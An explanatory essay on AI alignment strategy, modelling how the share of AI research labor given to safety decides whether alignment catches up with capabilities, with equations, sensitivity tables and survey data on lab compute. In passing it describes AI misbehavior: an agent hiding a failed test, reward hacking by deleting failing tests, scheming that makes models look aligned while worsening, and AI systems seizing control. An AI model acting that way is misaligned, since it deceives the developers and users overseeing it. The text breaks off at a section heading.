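# How much the share of AI labor given to safety decides whether alignment catches up with capabilities

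## The race between capabilities and alignment when AI does the research

Capabilities research enables AI systems to do more, such as writing longer programs or working for days without help. Alignment research tries to make those systems do what their developers and users intend, and to find out when they don't. Until recently, people did nearly all of both. AI systems now do a growing share of the work, and their labor can go to either kind of research. How a developer splits that labor might decide whether safety methods keep pace with the systems they are meant for. It might also matter less than other factors, such as how much extra labor speeds up each kind of research.

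To produce a new AI model, researchers propose a change to its design or training data, write the code, try the change on small models, start a large training run, watch the run for faults and measure the result. AI agents (programs in which a language model carries out many steps on its own) can do some of these tasks faster and more cheaply than people, so the next model arrives sooner. That model also makes a better agent than its predecessor, so the following round can go even faster.

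Safety research contains many of the same tasks, so the same agents could speed it up too. In the essay *AI for AI safety* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith notes that AI systems in this field already grade other models' outputs during training, label the parts of neural networks that researchers want to understand, and read models' written reasoning for signs of cheating. Safety researchers also use the same general coding and writing tools as everyone else. Carlsmith expects later systems to cover the whole process, from having an idea and criticizing it to running the experiment and interpreting the results.

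### AI-driven AI research in late 2026

*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, is the most detailed outside look at one developer. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, a small METR team spent 11 weeks studying internal data on model performance, computing power and staffing at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, the baseline period given by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it from growing.

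The twofold figure is uncertain. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and that it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Even the low end of the range is a speed-up, but much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be the tasks where AI improves fastest. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't rework the estimate.

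*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes a threshold for this situation in Anthropic's safety policy. The company counts progress as dramatically accelerated when capabilities advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automated research is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks METR's findings show that the company has already crossed it.

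Campbell (2026) reported in September, in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents at OpenAI complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. The agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs a finished model. OpenAI still calls people central to its research.

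*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than lose AI, even if it could hire the best people in the world. The forecast relies heavily on METR's uncertain estimate, but it explains why the division of AI labor has become a practical matter. None of these figures covers the pace of alignment research.

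### The basic terms

*AI labor* is the research work that AI systems do, counted by its effect on progress. An agent that takes an hour to find a bug that would have held up a team for a week supplies much more AI labor than a thousand agents that all repeat the same experiment, however much compute they use. The 26% figure above therefore doesn't translate directly into AI labor, because it is a share of the work, and some work advances a field much further than other work.

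The *capability level* is a single number for how able the most advanced systems are. A system that can finish a day's programming job alone has a higher capability level than one that can manage only an hour's. The *alignment level*, measured on the same scale, is the highest capability level at which developers can currently build and use systems safely. If a developer knows how to make the one-hour system trustworthy but not the one-day system, the alignment level equals the one-hour system's capability level, even if the one-day system has behaved well so far.

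The *gap* is the capability level minus the alignment level. On an invented scale, if the best systems are at 100 and developers can safely handle systems up to 80, the gap is 20. Alignment has *caught up* when the gap is zero or less, for example when the best systems have reached 120 and developers can safely handle systems up to 125.

A gap between capabilities and alignment can last for years without causing a catastrophe. An agent that hides a failed test from its user is misaligned, for example, but people can usually repair the damage. The *danger level* is the capability level by which alignment must catch up to avoid a catastrophe. It might be the point at which AI systems could take control from people and keep it if they tried. If that point is 150 on the invented scale, developers must close their gap of 20 while capabilities rise from 100 to 150. Nobody knows what the danger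 level really is, and it could change, since better security means a hostile system would need to be more capable to take control.

### A frontier, a safety range and two feedback loops

*Paths and waystations in AI safety* (Carlsmith, 2025) distinguishes a developer's capability frontier, the most powerful systems it has built or deployed so far, from its safety range, the most powerful systems it can build or deploy safely. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range.

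Carlsmith compares AI development to an expedition into a dark cave with patches of toxic slime, which give off poison gas when touched. The explorers carry a heat-lamp that melts the slime harmlessly and a weak flashlight for spotting it. The lamp represents safety progress, which extends the safety range, and the flashlight represents risk evaluation, the ability to tell how dangerous the next step is. The explorers also need enough self-control to stand still until they have cleared the way, which represents restraint in building more capable systems. A strong lamp lets them walk quickly, but they can survive with a weak one if they can see the slime and are willing to wait.

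In *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith adds two feedback loops to this picture. In the capabilities loop, more capable systems do better capabilities research, which pushes the frontier outward and improves the AI labor available for the next round. In the safety loop, developers assign safety work to the systems they can already use safely. If the work succeeds, the safety range grows to include more capable systems, which can then do better safety work. In what Carlsmith calls the bad case, the capabilities loop pushes the frontier beyond the safety range and people lose control.

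The safety loop can prevent this by outpacing the capabilities loop, so that the range always grows ahead of the frontier. It can also help restrain the capabilities loop, for instance by producing better forecasts of risk or better ways to verify an agreement between rival companies. Carlsmith notes in a footnote that a developer that stops advancing its frontier also stops improving the AI labor available for safety, so safety work continues with the same tools and the loop stops reinforcing itself.

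Carlsmith's central warning is that if AI labor speeds up capabilities research while alignment research still has to wait for people, the frontier will probably leave the safety range quickly unless there is a lot of sustained restraint. Giving safety a large share of AI labor therefore helps only to the extent that AI can do alignment research.

The best time to use it, on this view, is a "sweet spot" just below the danger level, when systems are capable enough to improve safety radically but cannot yet disempower humanity. Extra time then helps more than extra time earlier, because stronger AI labor can use it. Carlsmith is unsure that the sweet spot exists, since systems might become dangerous before they become useful for safety. Even if it does exist, developers might pass through it too quickly to use it.

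Some people reject the safety loop altogether because they think AI labor will stay unhelpful or unsafe until people make a radical advance in alignment by themselves. Carlsmith attributes a stronger view to the leadership of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that has long warned of catastrophe from AI. On this view, human researchers working without AI are not good enough either, so the world should halt AI development and enhance human intelligence first. If either view is right, the share of AI labor given to safety hardly matters, because developers can't trust what that labor produces. Carlsmith thinks it would be foolish to give up on such a powerful tool before anyone has seriously tried to use it, though he grants that the attempt might fail.

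### Two rising lines

A year later the computer scientist Boaz Barak drew a related picture in Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026). The graphs are "fake" because they show Barak's intuitions rather than data. In them, capabilities rise exponentially and alignment improves too, as more capable models follow their instructions and specifications better on several measures. But the stakes also rise with capability, so the line for how aligned models need to be is steeper than the line for how aligned they are.

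Alignment and capabilities can both improve while AI does more harm. Suppose an AI system handles 1,000 tasks a day and does something harmful in one of them. Its successor does something harmful in only one of every 10,000 tasks, but people trust it with 100,000 tasks a day, so it does harm ten times a day. If the tasks have also become more important, the damage grows more than tenfold.

Barak's alignment line shows how well-behaved models are at each level of capability, while Carlsmith's safety range shows how far up the capability scale developers can safely go. The range ends at the capability level where the actual alignment line falls below the required one. A steeper actual line extends the range, and Barak describes making it steeper as the main focus of his technical research.

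Barak doesn't expect AI to solve alignment by itself. He thinks progress will come from using more computing power to improve honesty, monitoring and obedience to intent through many rounds of experiments, which AI can assist, rather than from a single clever idea. He also thinks developers can't wait for an automated solution, because in the meantime they keep deploying AI in more consequential work, including capabilities research. His main good news is that alignment has kept improving even though models have arguably outgrown reliable human supervision. He credits this partly to the rarity of scheming, the covert pursuit of a model's own goals, which lets developers use one model to monitor another. If scheming became common, he warns, even measuring alignment would be hard, and models could appear better aligned while their actual alignment got worse.

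### What a single number hides

Both pictures simplify a lot by putting AI capability on a single scale. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objected in a comment on Carlsmith's essay that capability has many dimensions, though he accepted a single one as reasonable for a toy model. For example, the agents in the OpenAI results are strong at checking training runs and weak at inference code, so they have no obvious place on one scale. This matters because the skills needed for capabilities research might arrive before those needed for alignment research, and a single scale can't represent that gap.

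Wentworth had more doubts about the safety range. It could mean the most capable system that a company could deploy safely if it did everything right, or the most capable system that it would deploy safely in practice, given its actual confusion and coordination failures. These may differ greatly. Different companies also have different frontiers and safety ranges, and humanity's survival may depend on all of them. The frontier and the safety range are also not independent, since much of what changes one affects the other.

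Carlsmith had conceded much of this in footnotes. He replies that the idea still applies with more dimensions, where developers have to avoid unsafe regions instead of staying below a line, and that it works for any standard of safety. That seems right, but it doesn't help anyone measure a safety range.

A one-number model can show whether a given lead in capabilities shrinks or grows under stated assumptions, and which assumption has to change to reverse the result. It can also expose a bad inference, such as that doubling the labor given to safety must double the pace of alignment, because anyone using the model has to specify how labor affects pace. It can't predict the date of a catastrophe or determine which system is safe for which job.

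### Four quantities to compare

Several of the practical worries on Carlsmith's list correspond to quantities in such a model. He fears that developers will invest too little, that AI will become useful for capabilities research well before it becomes useful for safety, that people will be unable to evaluate the safety work, and that too little time will remain. The four quantities are these:

- The *safety share* is the fraction of AI labor that developers assign to making AI systems safe, and of the four it is the one they can most easily change by decision.
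- *Relative returns* are the progress in alignment from a unit of labor divided by the progress in capabilities from a unit of labor, so a value below one means that safety gets less out of the same work.
- *Verification* sets a limit when researchers can't check safety results as fast as AI systems produce them, because unchecked results pile up without making anything safer.
- The *starting gap* is how far alignment is behind when AI systems take over most of the research, and a larger one leaves more to make up before capabilities reach the danger level.

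## What counts as the safety share, and how large it is now

A developer's safety share depends on which projects it counts as safety and what total it divides their spending by, so the same lab could honestly report 3% or 60%.

If *L_S* is the AI labor that goes to safety and *L_C* the AI labor that goes to capabilities, the safety share is

$$f = \frac{L_S}{L_S + L_C}$$

The formula excludes AI systems that answer customers' questions, because they aren't doing research. AI labor is hard to measure, so published figures are based on stand-ins such as compute, money, staff or papers.

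### One invented lab, six percentages

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab has 100 units of compute. It uses 45 to serve customers, leaves 5 idle and spends 50 on research. Of those 50, training runs and experiments take 44 and research agents take 6. The safety teams get 3 of those 50 units, 2 for experiments and 1 for agents. The lab employs 400 researchers, 60 of them in safety, and publishes 30 papers a year, 18 of them about safety.

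| What the lab counts | Safety | Total | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All compute | 3 | 100 | 3% |
| Research compute | 3 | 50 | 6% |
| Compute for research agents | 1 | 6 | 17% |
| AI labor, if half the safety agents' work is redundant | 0.5 | 5.5 | 9% |
| Research staff | 60 | 400 | 15% |
| Publications | 18 | 30 | 60% |

The share of papers is high because this lab keeps most of its capabilities results secret. The share of research compute is low because training a large model takes many chips, while many safety experiments use small models or ones that are already trained. Only the AI labor row matches the formula, and it is also the only one the lab couldn't take directly from its records, because someone has to judge which work was redundant.

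Staff numbers used to be a fair guide to research effort, but they are becoming a worse one. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, interactive AI agents at the company worked six times as many hours as employees. A safety team with 15% of a lab's staff might direct 5% or 30% of the lab's agent hours, and the staff figure would be the same either way.

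### Work with more than one purpose

The numerator, safety labor, is also hard to define. A workable rule is to count labor as safety when it helps developers build or use more capable systems safely, whatever the motive. If a project advances both safety and capabilities, its labor has to be split between them.

Fixing reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task, can count as safety work even when the motive is commercial. For example, a coding model might delete a failing test instead of repairing the program. Customers hate this, so a company may fix it purely to sell a better product. The fix raises the alignment level if it is a general way to detect or train away cheating that still works on stronger models, but not if it only blocks the delete command in one product. The company may not know which kind of fix it has until the stronger model arrives.

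Interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a neural network, raises a different problem because its results can be used for both safety and capabilities. Suppose one team builds a tool for finding signs of deception in a model, and another team uses it to choose better training data. Building the tool counts as safety labor and choosing the data counts as capabilities labor, even though the safety work also sped up capabilities.

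Evaluations required by law also count as safety work, since a test reveals the same danger whether or not the developer had to run it. Carlsmith, however, distinguishes evaluating how dangerous a system is from making it safer. A lab that runs twice as many tests to satisfy a regulator will report a larger safety share without having any better method for making its systems safe. Reporting evaluations separately would be more informative.

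Regulators may need a stricter rule. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) want to limit the compute that companies spend on capabilities, so they classify work as capabilities if it advances capabilities at all, even when it also improves safety. Under this rule, the interpretability tool would no longer count as safety work, and the fix for reward hacking probably wouldn't either. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would also much rather misclassify harmless work as capabilities than miss real capabilities work, because companies will relabel projects to get around a limit. They reject the simplest definition, which would count everything an AI company does as capabilities, partly because companies could then not use their remaining compute to improve safety.

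That bias makes sense for a limit on capabilities, but it understates safety effort. The share left after removing capabilities also isn't purely safety, since Westover and Sheffield leave room in it for narrow product development.

Safeguard classifiers, which check customers' use for abuse, are another borderline item. In Dean and Larsen's hypothetical company disclosure, they take 4% of compute, while capabilities research takes 64% and other research takes 4%. Running the classifiers protects people, but it is an operating cost, not research. Counting it as safety would double the safety share from 4% to 8%.

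### Anthropic's 6%

The best public figure for a real lab comes from Anthropic. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that developers track how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and where compute goes. It included compute partly because compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

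Safety work took about 6% of Anthropic's AI research and development compute between July 13 and 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. AI-driven research and development took about 12%. If that 12% covers most of the compute that research agents use, the safety figure mainly reflects experiments and training runs and is a poor measure of AI labor.

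The measurement is also rough. The economist Li Gan, who models how a lab should divide its compute in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), notes that it relies on "best-effort labels" for a single week. Anthropic plans its compute as one pool rather than by workload, so it has no long-standing breakdown to check the labels against. A large training run that week would have lowered the percentage even if every safety researcher had worked as usual.

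Anthropic cautioned that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, so the 6% figure can't represent its whole safety effort, according to the Chinese technology outlet IT Home (IT之家) in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). The caveat is fair, though it also suits the company. The share of a lab's AI labor that goes to safety could be much larger than 6%, or it could be smaller if agents are better at capabilities work and safety teams use them less.

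So the figure supports only the conclusion that the safety share of research compute was in single digits that week at one lab that presents itself as unusually concerned with safety. It can't show a trend, and it doesn't cover other companies. Anthropic says it plans to give outside evaluators enough access to monitor such numbers, which would help them check which work is labeled as safety.

Safety's share of all compute is smaller still. Gan calculates from Anthropic's securities filing that paying customers accounted for at most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026, which leaves at least 73% for research, model development, internal use and free users. If research took exactly 73%, safety would have received a little over 4% of the total. This conversion is rough because it combines six months of spending with one week of compute.

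### What a count of papers shows

Publications are easier for outsiders to count. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) covers 59 OpenAI blog posts from 2016 to 2025, 86 Anthropic posts from 2021 to 2025 and 233 Google DeepMind papers from 2023 onward. Finke used a language model to estimate, from each title, the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. He then rounded the safety probability to yes or no and fitted a curve over time for each company.

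The safety share of Anthropic's posts fell sharply over the period, while OpenAI's rose and DeepMind's rose slightly. Finke found the Anthropic result the most surprising, but suggested that Anthropic's safety research might not have shrunk. Instead, people working on products such as its coding agent might have started publishing more.

Commenters on Finke's cross-posted version found further problems. The count missed many of Anthropic's safety posts, which appear only on a separate alignment blog. DeepMind publishes a lot of science unrelated to its main language models, which makes its safety share look small. The most damaging objection is that labs rarely publish work that improves their best models, so a lab's safety share of publications can rise because the lab has become more secretive about capabilities. The count is useful for studying what labs choose to tell the public, but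 its percentages are not suitable for a model of the race between alignment and capabilities.

### Pledges

In July 2023 OpenAI pledged to use 20% of the compute it had secured to date, over the next four years, to align superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The pledge is for a fixed amount of compute, so its share of the total shrinks as OpenAI secures more. If a company with 100 units of compute promises 20 of them and then grows to 1,000 units, those 20 are 2% of its compute.

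OpenAI dissolved the team responsible for this research in May 2024, after both of its leaders had left. One of them, Jan Leike, said publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. The pledge suggests what a leading lab once considered reasonable to promise, but it is poor evidence of how much safety research received.

In *Science* in 2024, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. A budget includes salaries as well as chips, and "ethical use" covers more than keeping AI systems under control. A lab could meet the target by hiring many people for safety work while leaving nearly all its AI agents on capabilities. A third is still a useful reference point because it is a prominent demand from respected researchers and is several times higher than Anthropic's figure.

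### The proposed compute floors

The forecasting group AI Futures Project published the most detailed proposal, *How to pace the US frontier*, in August 2026. The proposal would have the US government require companies to use at least 70% of their compute for serving outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that they publish, leaving at most 5% for capabilities. The 70% minimum lets companies keep earning money while they do less research.

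The group expects regulators to have great difficulty telling safety research from capabilities research, because companies know more about their own work and most projects will probably mix the two. It proposes that regulators instead check whether the research is published. A company would then have little reason to use its safety compute to improve its models, since it would have to pay for all of that compute and share the results with every competitor.

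A company that must publish its code may keep its best models and methods out of the safety experiments, so the results may not apply to the systems that matter most. The group would therefore let companies withhold some code, such as code that reveals a model's design, and let them ask auditors for further exceptions. It would start with a safety floor of about 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies spent all of it on capabilities, and raise the floor once the system seemed to work. It also suggests a limit on each company's monthly risk, which would not set a safety share in advance.

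The customer floor also has loopholes. An outside firm could buy a company's AI services, use them to generate training data and sell that data back to the company. The group would ban companies from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' data.

Other proposals leave the safety share more open. IFP, a US policy institute, would move resources away from automated research only after that research crossed a risk threshold, and the resources could go to either safety or wider use of existing AI. In the blog version of their proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) favor a 15% cap on capabilities compute from January 2027. A company could obey the cap and use all the freed compute to serve customers. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that the cap would delay an intelligence explosion (a burst of very fast progress driven by AI research) by a year, and they think this alone would most likely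 not prevent an AI takeover.

All of these schemes need better figures than one company's estimate for one week. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) wants companies to report regularly how they divide compute between AI research, safety research and customers, with outside auditors checking the reports. Dean and Larsen believe strong audits could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. If they mean 6% of all compute, the error could exceed the entire safety allocation in their example.

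### The range worth testing

The published numbers are easier to compare as shares of research compute, which excludes idle chips and the compute used for customers and safeguard classifiers. The conversions are simple arithmetic on the published splits.

| Figure | As published | Share of research compute |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, one week of July 2026 | 6% of research compute | 6% |
| Dean and Larsen's example, before reallocation | 4% of all compute | 6% |
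| Gan's assumed starting split | 5% of all compute | 9% |
| Bengio and colleagues' demand | 33% of research budgets | 33%, if compute follows money |
| Dean and Larsen's example, after reallocation | 11% of all compute | 37% |
| AI Futures Project's floors | 25% of all compute | 83% |

The rows from Dean and Larsen count all their non-capabilities research as safety, so they slightly overstate the safety share. OpenAI's pledge isn't in the table because converting it would require knowing how much compute the company had in 2023 and has now.

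A reasonable test of how much the safety share matters would vary it from about 5% to about a third. The lower end is close to the only measurement, and the upper end is a demand that a lab could meet while still doing mostly capabilities research. If total research labor is fixed, moving from 6% to a third multiplies safety labor by more than five and cuts capabilities labor by less than 30%. The current share is uncertain, so a conclusion that depends on it being exactly 6% deserves little trust. In the invented lab, 6% of research compute corresponded to 9% of AI labor, or 17% if none of the agents' work was redundant.

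The floors behind the 83% figure also shrink research as a whole. Compared with Dean and Larsen's example before reallocation, they would raise safety from 4% to 25% of all compute, about sixfold, and cut capabilities from 64% to 5%, or by more than nine-tenths. If alignment caught up under such a rule, the slowdown in capabilities might have contributed more than the extra safety work.

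## The simplest model solved: what share is enough

Whether alignment can catch up with 6% of AI labor, or with a third, depends on how much progress that labor produces and how far behind alignment is. Two equations are enough to calculate the minimum share. The numbers below are illustrative unless they come from a named source.

Economists have built similar models. Jones (2016), in *Life and Growth*, divides new ideas into those that raise consumption and those that save lives. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes that model and a later one by Leopold Aschenbrenner as economies in which inventors choose between conventional technology and safety technology. The two-equation model is much cruder. It takes the division of labor as given and shows only whether alignment catches up before capabilities reach the danger level.

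### The two equations

Let *L* be the total AI labor that goes to research and *f* the safety share. Capabilities research then gets (1 − *f*)*L* and alignment research gets *fL*. The capability level *C* and the alignment level *A* rise at these rates:

$$\frac{dC}{dt} = a\,[(1-f)L]^{\lambda} \qquad\qquad \frac{dA}{dt} = b\,[fL]^{\lambda}$$

The constants *a* and *b* measure how productive the two kinds of research are. The returns exponent λ (lambda) measures how strongly the pace of progress responds to more labor. If λ is 1, doubling the labor doubles the pace. If λ is 0.5, doubling the labor raises the pace by 41%, and doubling the pace takes four times the labor.

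Researchers usually assume an exponent below 1 because large groups waste effort. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that extra workers help only to the extent that the work can be divided, coordinated and combined. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) likewise sets λ at no more than 1 and treats a lower value as a penalty for working in parallel. Gan and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) both use 0.5, though they apply it to compute rather than labor. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.75 for research in the economy as a whole. None of these values was measured in alignment research, so the 0.5 used here is a convention.

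Dividing the second equation by the first gives the progress in alignment for each point of progress in capabilities:

$$R = \frac{dA}{dC} = \frac{b\,[fL]^{\lambda}}{a\,[(1-f)L]^{\lambda}} = \rho\left(\frac{f}{1-f}\right)^{\lambda}, \qquad \rho = \frac{b}{a}$$

If *R* is 1, alignment rises as fast as capabilities and the gap between them stays the same. The gap widens if *R* is below 1 and shrinks if it is above 1. The relative returns, ρ (rho), are the value *R* would have if the lab split its labor evenly. If ρ is 3, an even split would gain three points of alignment for every point of capability.

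### Solving for the share

Call the starting gap *G* and the distance from today's capability level to the danger level *D*. By the time capabilities have risen by *x* points, alignment has risen by *Rx*, so the gap has changed from *G* to *G* + *x* − *Rx*. It reaches zero when *x* equals *G*/(*R* − 1), and that has to happen before *x* passes *D*. Rearranging gives the condition for catching up:

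$$R \ge 1 + \frac{G}{D}$$

While capabilities cover the distance *D*, alignment has to cover the same distance plus the starting gap. Putting in the formula for *R* and solving for *f* gives the threshold share:

$$f^{*} = \frac{q}{1+q}, \qquad q = \left(\frac{1+G/D}{\rho}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

Here *q* is the smallest sufficient ratio of safety labor to capabilities labor.

On the invented scale used earlier, the best systems are at 100 and the gap is 20. If the danger level is 140 this time, the distance is 40, *G*/*D* is 0.5 and alignment needs an *R* of at least 1.5. With λ at 0.5 and ρ at 3, *q* is (1.5/3)², or 0.25. The lab needs one unit of safety labor for every four units of capabilities labor, which is a safety share of 20%. Alignment then gains 60 points while capabilities gain 40, and both reach 140 at the same time.

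If ρ is 6 instead, *q* falls to 0.0625 and the threshold is about 6%, which is roughly Anthropic's measured share of research compute. If ρ is 1.5, *q* is 1 and the threshold is 50%. A fourfold drop in relative returns therefore raises the share of AI labor a lab would have to give to safety from about 6% to half. With ρ at 3, a 6% share gives an *R* of only 0.76. Alignment would be at about 110 when capabilities reached 140, so the gap would have grown from 20 to 30.

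Closing the starting gap accounts for only part of the 20%. If there were no gap, the lab would still need a 10% share to stop one from opening.

### Why the speed of takeoff drops out

Total labor *L* appears in both equations but not in *R*, because it cancels in the division. Suppose a lab with a 20% safety share gains 4 points of capability and 6 points of alignment a month. Capabilities reach the danger level after ten months, and by then alignment has gained 60 points. If the lab had four times as much AI labor, both rates would double, so capabilities would reach the danger level after five months and alignment would again have gained 60 points.

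The result is the same if labor grows, even if it grows explosively because better systems do better research. Safety and capabilities research always draw on the same pool of labor, so faster growth brings the outcome sooner without changing it.

A commenter on the essay *Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment* makes a similar argument without the algebra. If a company spends 5% of its resources on alignment now and still does when its systems reach human level, alignment might keep pace, because the alignment workforce becomes more powerful as the problem becomes harder. The essay predicts that companies will use nearly all their human-level AI for capabilities, as they do with their human researchers today, so capabilities will probably outpace safety. In the two-equation model, a share that stays small may or may not be enough, and the speed of takeoff doesn't determine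 which.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that faster development leaves less time at each capability level for safety research. It does leave fewer months, but nothing is lost if each month brings proportionally more alignment progress. The objection holds when some alignment progress takes calendar time no matter how much labor is available. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) gives examples outside the laboratory, such as economic policies and legal rules, which take time to put in place.

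If the lab gives only 10% of its labor to safety, *R* is 1 and labor alone never shrinks the gap of 20. Suppose, though, that watching deployed systems adds two points of alignment a month. The 10% share is then enough if capabilities take ten months to reach the danger level, because the added points close the gap exactly, but if capabilities take only five months, half the gap remains.

Gan's model has this property too. Safety knowledge grows with the share of compute given to safety, not the amount, so doubling all of a lab's compute speeds up capabilities but not safety. Half of the safety learning that happens at the starting share would continue with no dedicated compute, for example because the lab studies the models it has already deployed. Gan assumed these features rather than estimating them, but they are at least as plausible as perfect cancellation.

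Cancellation also requires AI labor to be as useful for alignment as for capabilities, or at least to become more useful for both at the same rate. Carlsmith's central warning concerns this condition. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that most areas of capabilities research will speed up tenfold before safety research does, because capabilities research gives clearer feedback and depends more on engineering than on new insights. The forecast is based on about a week of thought and a very uncertain model, but such a lag would do a lot of damage.

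In the 20% case, a tenfold speed-up for capabilities alone would cut *R* from 1.5 to 0.15. If the speed-up lasted while capabilities rose by ten points, the gap would grow from 20 to 28.5, and capabilities would be only 30 points below the danger level. Even if safety research then sped up tenfold as well, the lab would need to give safety about 30% of its AI labor until capabilities reached that level.

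The two exponents also have to be equal. Otherwise *L* doesn't fully cancel out of the ratio, and more labor favors one side. And relative returns have to stay the same as capabilities rise. If ρ changes, the average of *R* over the whole distance determines how far alignment gets.

### When speed changes the risk itself

The model assumes that danger starts at a single level of capabilities. Alignment has either caught up when capabilities reach that level or it hasn't, and time spent with a gap at lower levels adds no risk. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) shows what happens under other assumptions. It adds up the risk of catastrophe over levels of technology instead of years, which is the same step as dividing the alignment equation by the capabilities equation.

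In one of their cases the risk is transitional: it comes from developing each new technology. If every dangerous experiment carries a fixed risk however many run at once, doing them all sooner leaves the total risk unchanged, so speed doesn't matter here either. In another case the risk comes from living at a dangerous level of technology, so every extra year there adds more. Moving faster then lowers the total, provided that higher levels eventually become safe enough for survival to be possible.

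Both results need what Trammell and Aschenbrenner call a perfectly balanced acceleration, in which everything that affects risk speeds up together. They also give an unbalanced example. Suppose the yearly risk equals the technology level multiplied by a safety factor that shrinks on a fixed schedule, as 1/(1 + *t*)² after *t* years. If technology grows slightly slower than linearly, the total risk over all time is finite and humanity might survive. If it grows slightly faster than that with the same safety schedule, the total is infinite and catastrophe is certain. A lab whose AI labor speeds up only capabilities is much closer to this example than to the balanced case.

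### Halving and doubling each input

The 20% case is exactly at the threshold, so it is a convenient place to compare the inputs. The table changes one input at a time and keeps λ at 0.5.

| Input | Value in the 20% case | Halved | Doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety share *f* | 20% | *R* = 1.0, needs 1.5 | *R* = 2.45, needs 1.5 |
| Relative returns ρ | 3 | *R* = 0.75, needs 1.5 | *R* = 3.0, needs 1.5 |
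| Starting gap over distance, *G*/*D* | 0.5 | *R* = 1.5, needs 1.25 | *R* = 1.5, needs 2.0 |

Relative returns, ρ, matter most. Doubling ρ always doubles *R*, whereas doubling the share from 20% to 40% multiplies *R* by 1.63. Halving the share keeps the gap at its starting size, but halving ρ makes the gap grow, because alignment then gains only three points for every four that capabilities gain.

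The starting gap matters least, because alignment has to match every new point of capability whatever the gap is. Doubling *G*/*D* raises the required *R* by only a third. Halving the relative gap would lower the threshold share to 15% and doubling it would raise the share to 31%, while the same changes in ρ would give 6% and 50%. The gap would matter more if it were large compared with the remaining distance. If capabilities were only ten points from the danger level and alignment were still 20 points behind, *R* would have to be 3 and the threshold would be 50%.

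### What a low exponent does

With a 20% share, capabilities research gets four times as much labor as alignment research. Before accounting for relative returns, that makes it four times as fast if λ is 1, but only twice as fast if λ is 0.5, because most of the extra labor goes into duplicated or badly coordinated work. A small share therefore leaves alignment less far behind when λ is low. Raising the share also helps less, because the added safety labor has diminishing returns too.

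The next table keeps ρ at 3 and the required *R* at 1.5.

| λ | *R* at a 20% share | *R* at a 40% share | Effect of doubling the share | Threshold share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.12 | 2.71 | 1.28 times | 6% |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 2.45 | 1.63 times | 20% |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 2.21 | 2.09 times | 28% |
| 1 | 0.75 | 2.00 | 2.67 times | 33% |
| 1.4 | 0.43 | 1.70 | 3.95 times | 38% |

The last row is more plausible than it looks. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites Whitfill's estimate of 1.40 for the effect of research labor on software quality. An exponent above 1 means that doubling the labor more than doubles the pace, so if safety gets a small share of the labor, its pace trails that of capabilities by a larger factor than its labor does.

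A low exponent λ helps only when the relative returns ρ are high enough. If ρ is 1 and alignment needs an *R* of 1.5, an equal split isn't enough. Safety then needs 60% of the AI labor if λ is 1, 69% if λ is 0.5 and 84% if λ is 0.25. As λ approaches zero, the division of labor stops mattering, and whether alignment reaches the required *R* depends almost entirely on whether ρ is above it.

A low exponent also makes it harder for a lab that can see it is falling behind to catch up. Suppose a lab with a 6% safety share finds that alignment is gaining 0.76 points for each point of capability, when it needs 1.5. It has to roughly double *R*. That takes a share of 11% if λ is 1, 20% if λ is 0.5, and about 50% if λ is 0.25. The earlier table holds relative returns fixed, so a low exponent makes the initial 6% look better. Here the lab has already seen how well its 6% works, so the exponent only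 affects how hard it is to improve on that.

### More safety work and slower capabilities

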